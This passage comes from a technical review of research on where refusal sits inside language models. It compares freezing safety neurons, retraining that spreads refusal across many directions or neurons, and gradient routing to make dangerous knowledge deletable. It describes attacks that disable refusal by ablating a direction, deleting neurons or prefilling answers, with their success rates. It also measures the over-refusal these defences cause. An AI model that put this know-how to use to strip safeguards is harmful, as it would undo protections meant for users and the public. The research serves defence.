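Freezing slows the loss of refusal without stopping it. It prevented 39% to 66% of the damage in Llama 2, but only 11% to 33% in Llama 3. Freezing hindered the new training only slightly. With twice as many passes through the data, the partly frozen models reached the same or lower training loss and did about as well on ten ordinary tests.

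Li and Kim also ran the two earlier freezing methods on Llama 2. After training on Alpaca, the HEx-PHI ASR was 18.4% with nothing frozen, 13.3% with the neurons of Zhao and colleagues frozen, and 12.1% with the block of layers frozen. Their own method reached 8.2% when it froze about 28% of the model, the same share as the block of layers. On AdvBench, judged by Llama Guard, both earlier methods did slightly worse than no freezing, though the difference was only four to eight prompts out of 520.

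They offer a good explanation for the weakness of the neuron method, which looks for the smallest set of neurons whose removal breaks refusal. Protecting those neurons doesn't protect the other parts that refusal depends on, so a developer may have to protect many more parts than the method finds.

The main difference between these results and the seemingly contradictory 2024 ones was present even without freezing. Wei and colleagues saw an ASR of 94% on AdvBench after ordinary training on 100 Alpaca examples. Li and Kim also trained Llama 2 7B chat on Alpaca and tested it on AdvBench with a list of refusal phrases, but saw an ASR of 5.3%. That gap is far larger than any effect of freezing in either study. It must come from how the models were trained or prompted, so the 2024 study was in effect testing freezing under much harsher conditions. In that study's one mild condition, which used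 ten examples, freezing gave the same kind of partial protection that the later study found.

It is also unclear how much of the protection depends on freezing the right units. Li and Kim point out that LoRA and two other lightweight training methods weakened refusal more than ordinary fine-tuning, so training fewer parameters does not in itself protect refusal. But those methods can still change what every layer does, so freezing an equal number of random units would be a fairer control. The results from SPA suggest that this comparison might show a real benefit from choosing the units well.

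In the same paper's last experiment, the researchers trained only the 20% of the first Llama 7B that seemed most redundant, using the Alpaca dataset. The model learned to follow instructions about as well as with full training. Its score on school mathematics rose from 9.2% to 13.4%, whereas full training lowered it to 8.8%. Its general knowledge score improved less, reaching 33.7% compared with 37.8% under full training. The researchers present this as support for adding safety in spare parts of a network, but Alpaca is data for training helpfulness, so it is still a guess that the method would work for safety.

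### What a localised repair should have to pass

A repair that lowers the ASR on one collection of prompts could have done so in many ways, some of them useless to a developer. Five further tests would separate the useful ones from the rest:

- **New kinds of harm.** Leave a whole category, such as fraud, out of the search and the training, and test on it.
- **Other languages.** Safety neurons for different languages overlap only in part, so check that a repair made with English prompts also works in others.
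- **Later fine-tuning.** Train the repaired model on harmless everyday instructions, with realistic settings, and measure refusal again.
- **Borderline requests.** Count refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous.
- **Adaptive attack.** Let the attacker work against the repaired model, with knowledge of the repair.

The table compares the methods on these tests. A dash means that the main experiments include no such test.

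| Method | New harmful prompts | Other languages | Later fine-tuning | Borderline requests | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SET | Passed on two new collections | – | – | – | – |
| SPA | Passed on two new collections | – | Passed on three mild tasks | – | – |
| NeST | Passed on a second set of jailbreaks | – | Repairs the damage afterwards | Easy requests only | Passed one weak attack |
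| Weight scaling | Passed on AdvBench | – | – | Worse in five of six models | Partly passed |
| Tripwire | Passed on AdvBench | – | – | – | Unclear |
| Freezing by Li and Kim | Partly passed on HEx-PHI | – | Partly passed | – | – |

The first column makes the methods look better than they are. Each method was tested on prompts that its search had not used, but the prompt collections cover many of the same subjects, and none of these studies held back a whole category of harm for testing. The models repaired with NeST include some trained for Russian, Japanese and Korean, but its language column is still empty because the attack prompts came from the same collection as before. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how further training would affect their circuit.

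The attack used to test NeST was weak, succeeding in only 0.78% of 20,000 attempts before the repair and 0.03% after it. Behrouzi and colleagues ran it on Phi-4, a Microsoft model, using a tool that mutates known jailbreaks. They exclude attackers who can see the weights, which is reasonable for a model behind a company's interface but means the test doesn't cover models that people can download.

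Every method in the table was built to make a model refuse more or keep refusing. The hospital's developer wants to remove one refusal and keep the others, so the hospital would need one more test. In the closest result, weight scaling slightly reduced Llama 2's refusals of harmless requests, from 69.4% to 64.2%, though it was meant to strengthen refusal.

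## Choosing in training where safety will sit

Most repairs confined to a few parameters begin with a search for structure that ordinary training happened to produce, and different searches often find different structure. A developer can avoid the search by choosing the structure first and training the model to have it. Some researchers have tried to spread refusal over many parts of the model so that it is hard to remove. Others have tried to confine a dangerous capability to a few chosen parts so that the developer can delete it.

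### Refusal as a single point of failure

Engineers call an electric lock fail-open if it opens when the power fails, and fail-closed if it stays shut. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that refusal in current models is fail-open. In four chat models, removing one refusal direction raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%. Six kinds of jailbreak also weakened the activation along that direction, by up to 83%. Models may have several separable refusal signals, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, but the others offer little protection if losing one is enough to make refusal fail.

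The weakened direction could be a side effect of a successful jailbreak rather than its cause. Coalson and Hong tested this in a version of Gemma 2 9B with extra training in recovering from harmful openings. An attack that reverses the order of the words in a request succeeded 82% of the time and cut activation along the direction by 96%. Restoring the direction while the model wrote its answer reduced the attack's success rate to zero, whereas adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%.

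If this is right, a safety mechanism compact enough for a developer to edit is also compact enough for an attacker to disable.

### Disabling refusal directions one after another

Coalson and Hong start from a finished chat model and go through the same cycle ten times. They search for a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing, and add it to a list. They then remove every direction on the list from the model's activations,

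$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h$$

where $h$ is the residual stream and the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the $k$ directions found so far. With this removal in force at every layer and token, they train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests. Suppose a prompt's activation is (5, 5, 2) and the first two rounds found the first and second axes. The removal leaves (0, 0, 2), so the model can only learn to refuse by using the third number. The next search will probably find the third axis, and the next round of training will remove that too.

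To discourage blanket refusal, the researchers also train on 4,700 harmless requests, with nothing removed, and keep the model's answers close to the original model's. The table shows the results before and after training. The harmless requests in the table are 50 XSTest prompts.

| Model | Average ASR, six jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused | Average accuracy, six ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
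| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 28% → 54% | 58.5% → 57.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 2% → 8% | 61.2% → 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 2% → 12% | 61.2% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 0% → 24% | 67.5% → 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 6% → 4% | 68.4% → 68.0% |

The gain in robustness is convincing, because the researchers optimised three of the six attacks afresh against each retrained model. It is less clear that the gain depends on having many directions. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training without building any particular structure, had an average attack success rate of 2.1%, compared with 1.6% for the new method. The difference was not statistically significant. However, latent adversarial training refused 39% of the XSTest prompts, about twice as many as the new method.

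Coalson and Hong say their method prevents excessive over-refusal and report that the retrained models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests. That figure averages compliance on XSTest with compliance on everyday instructions that these models almost never refuse. On XSTest alone, the average refusal rate rose from 7.6% to 20.4%, even though the training had included 200 other prompts from the same benchmark.

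### Redundant, or only moved?

A model with a low ASR may have several working refusal mechanisms or only one that has moved. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions together in Llama 3 8B, the ASR on plain harmful requests rose only from 0% to 1%. They also trained a comparison model in which each round disabled only the newest direction. Removing all ten from that model raised the ASR to 97%. However, the main method had trained the first model under nearly the same condition as the test, so one would expect its ASR to stay low.

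A fresh search on the finished model is a harder test, because it can find whatever the model now relies on. Removing one newly optimised direction from the retrained Llama 3 gave an attack success rate of 17%, compared with 93% for the original. In three other retrained models, the rate was at most 1.5%. Retraining had therefore not simply moved refusal to one new direction, but the test removed only one direction, and an attacker could keep searching.

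Llama 3 probably has fewer than ten working refusal mechanisms. When the researchers added the ten directions to harmless prompts one at a time, five of them cut the share of prompts the model answered to below 80%, and only three cut it to below 10%. The last five directions hardly activated on harmful prompts. Jailbreaks weakened each of the first five by 10% to 58%, but never switched them all off.

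The retrained Llama 3 also had one serious weakness. When an attacker supplied the first words of a compliant answer, the attack succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. Across all five models, the average success rate of this attack fell from 50% to 22%. The new directions in Llama 3 may all feed one decision at the start of the answer. That decision would then be a single point of failure, even if no single direction in activation space is one.

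### Spreading refusal across neurons

In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) apply a similar cycle to neurons while a developer fine-tunes a model for another task. Every 200 steps, they fit a probe at each layer to 750 harmful and 750 harmless prompts, and select the 5% of neurons that contribute most to a "harmful" classification. They set those neurons to zero and train the model to refuse harmful prompts without them. A further loss term keeps the output close to what the model would produce with those neurons active. By the next round of probes, other neurons should have taken over part of this role, and the new probes can select those too.

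Learning to refuse often conflicts with learning the developer's task. When the two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ point in opposing directions, the method picks one at random and removes the part of it that opposes the other:

$$\hat g_1 = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2$$

If $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$, the corrected $g_1$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is at right angles to $g_2$ and so no longer opposes it.

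Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether film reviews are positive, then attacked it by finding and deleting its safety neurons. The attack success rate was 89% without the defence and 4% with it. Repeating the search and deletion five times raised the rate to 9%. The defence's repeated search for safety neurons during training seems to matter, because the simpler attack had a 29% success rate when the researchers used a list of neurons fixed at the start. Accuracy on the reviews fell by one percentage point. On school mathematics, it fell by three points in Llama and seven in Qwen2.5 7B.

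These tests leave over-refusal open, because Gao and colleagues measured only task accuracy and ASR.

Their theoretical guarantee doesn't support spreading safety across more neurons either. It gives the attacker's chance of success at the neurons as $1-(1-\alpha)^s$, where $s$ is the number of safety neurons open to attack and $\alpha$ is the chance of exploiting each one. This is the chance of exploiting at least one neuron, so it grows as safety spreads to more of them. With two neurons and $\alpha = 0.5$, it is 75%. If the neurons were true backups for each other, the attacker would have to exploit both, and the chance would be 25%.

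Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, search for the safety neurons only once. Throughout training, their method, Distributed Safety Alignment, switches off the 8,000 MLP neurons that contribute most to refusals, along with a random 15% of the others, redrawn at each step. Before this training, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 279 of 313 requests when the researchers deleted its safety neurons. Afterwards it gave 9, and it still answered the harmless requests in a control test. But ordinary refusal training on the same data, with no neurons switched off, cut that number to 38 or fewer, so most of the improvement came from the extra refusal training.

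Xie and colleagues also tested a different attack, removing the refusal direction. Under this attack, the original Qwen2.5 7B gave 299 harmful answers and the retrained one gave 289. Refusal no longer depended on a small set of neurons, but the neurons apparently still wrote to one direction, so removing it cancelled all their effects at once. The same training did help Llama 3.2 3B, where harmful answers fell from 133 to 17. A developer who wants redundancy has to test for it separately among neurons and among directions.

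A related method in *Moving the Safety Barrier* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) freezes the existing safety neurons and trains the other weights on cases where refusal fails without those neurons. In Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced the number of harmful answers after deletion from 279 to 26, even though the researchers searched the retrained model again for the neurons to delete.

### Confining a capability so that a developer can delete it

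In ordinary training, any example can update any weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose which examples update which weights. The model processes each text as usual, but as the training algorithm works backwards from the error, it multiplies the derivatives by a mask that depends on the text's label. A mask value of 0 blocks an update, and 1 lets it through.

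One way to make a capability removable is to add extra neurons to some layers and then train the model from scratch. On words labelled as belonging to the capability, the original weights in those layers learn more slowly, not at all, or in reverse, while the extra neurons learn normally. The final steps are to delete the extra neurons and train the model briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage from the deletion.

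A developer with perfect labels could leave the dangerous text out of training. Real labels miss a lot of it, which gives routing an advantage because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned to predict labelled text about viruses, they also help to predict unlabelled text about viruses. That leaves less error for the other weights to learn from, so those weights pick up less of the knowledge.

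Cloud and colleagues tested this on a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. They tried to remove the model's knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees. When some of those stories had no label, routing removed more than filtering did. When all of them were labelled, filtering held up better against retraining. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories.

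The evidence from their larger model, with 700 million parameters, is weaker. They routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss more on ordinary web pages (by 1.94) than on texts about hazardous biology (by 1.69). The hazardous texts were affected more only after the model was briefly retrained on web pages to repair the damage. After further retraining on two of the hazardous texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on such texts, compared with 0.03 on web pages.

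### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improve on this by masking the updates to the weights themselves, in every layer. In their main experiment, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to make its knowledge of biology removable. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer, and treated three kinds of text differently:

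| Text | While the model reads it | Weights it can update |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All weights active | Reserved weights only |
| A random 10% of the rest | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Everything else | All weights active | All weights |

Training as described in the second row teaches the model to work without the reserved weights, so setting them to zero afterwards does less damage. The third row allows for mistakes in the labels, since an article about a chemist may contain some biology.

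Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge escapes by training a smaller model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target for deletion. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on just under one million Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled material had leaked. Larger models leaked less, though the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

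They then fine-tuned the Wikipedia models on biology and counted the steps until each knew as much as a model trained on everything:

| How the model lost biology | Steps to regain it |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

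The removal lasted about as long as if the model had never trained on the articles. Edits to finished models, such as those by Proud and Fram, have been easier to reverse. Masking cannot do much better than filtering, because anyone with enough biology text can teach the model the subject again. Masking also lost the equivalent of 5% to 6% of the training computation. Shilov and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with anything dangerous, and the models were far too small for such a test.

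*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) later extended the idea to larger models. Its method, GRAM, gives each dangerous subject its own small module, which a provider can switch on or off according to how far it trusts a user. A single GRAM model approximated five models trained on separately filtered data. This result held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, according to a copy of the team's summary posted as *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*. Anthropic, which took part in the research, has not used the method in its production models. The question in the post's title is a fair objection, because a capable model might work out missing knowledge from what it still knows.

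*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same procedure to bad behaviour in reinforcement learning, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Training updates only small add-on modules and leaves the pretrained model frozen, so a developer does not need to repeat the pretraining. The monitors that label the bad behaviour have systematic blind spots, as they would in practice. This approach may suit behaviour such as cheating on tasks better than a search based on refusals, because the developer can route the behaviour as the model learns it.

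### What each structure costs

Suppose a model has ten refusal mechanisms and refuses whenever any of them is triggered. An attack that disables each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, disables all ten only 35% of the time. But if each mechanism is also wrongly triggered by 2% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, again independently, the model refuses 18% of those requests. Real mechanisms are not independent, so both effects should be smaller. XSTest refusals rose in four of Coalson and Hong's five models, which is consistent with this, although ordinary refusal training often raises them too.

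Spreading safety behaviour out also makes a mistaken refusal harder to correct, because the hospital's developer would have to adjust every mechanism that reacts to the nurses' question. The mechanisms may also be harder to separate from other abilities. When Coalson and Hong deleted safety neurons, three of their four original models reached an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 85% while losing less than 8% of their accuracy. The retrained models lost about 19% before the ASR passed 85%. The larger loss deters an attacker who wants a useful model, but a developer who edits refusal also risks doing more damage to other abilities.

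Confining a capability to a module, by contrast, lets the developer delete it without searching for it. But the developer has to name the dangerous subject before training, label enough text about it, and train again if the choice was wrong. Some knowledge also has both safe and dangerous uses. A nurse needs to know the largest safe dose of a painkiller to avoid an overdose, and a poisoner could use the same figure to cause one. A module cannot separate the two uses. A provider could keep the whole subject in a module and switch it on for hospitals, but it would then have to decide whom to trust.

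There is a good case for spreading safe conduct across a model and concentrating dangerous knowledge, because developers want safe conduct to be hard to remove and dangerous knowledge to be easy to remove. Each measure would also cover some of the other's failures. A jailbreak that defeated every refusal would extract less from a model without the module containing dangerous knowledge, and refusal would still apply to harms that nobody had labelled. Shilov and colleagues present removal as one layer of defence among several. They expect it to fail when an attacker puts the missing information into the prompt, in which case the model would still need to refuse.

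Shilov and colleagues and Coalson and Hong each tested only one of these two methods. Shilov and colleagues trained small models from scratch and did not teach them to refuse, while Coalson and Hong retrained chat models whose dangerous knowledge had not been confined to a module. The two methods might interfere with each other. If a developer taught refusal with the dangerous module switched on, some of the refusal could end up inside the module and be lost when it is removed. A model that had lost its knowledge of pathogens might also be worse at recognising dangerous requests about them. Researchers could test for these problems by giving a model a removable module, repeatedly disabling the model's refusal during training to spread it out, and measuring jailbreaks, refusals of harmless requests and relearning with the module on and off.
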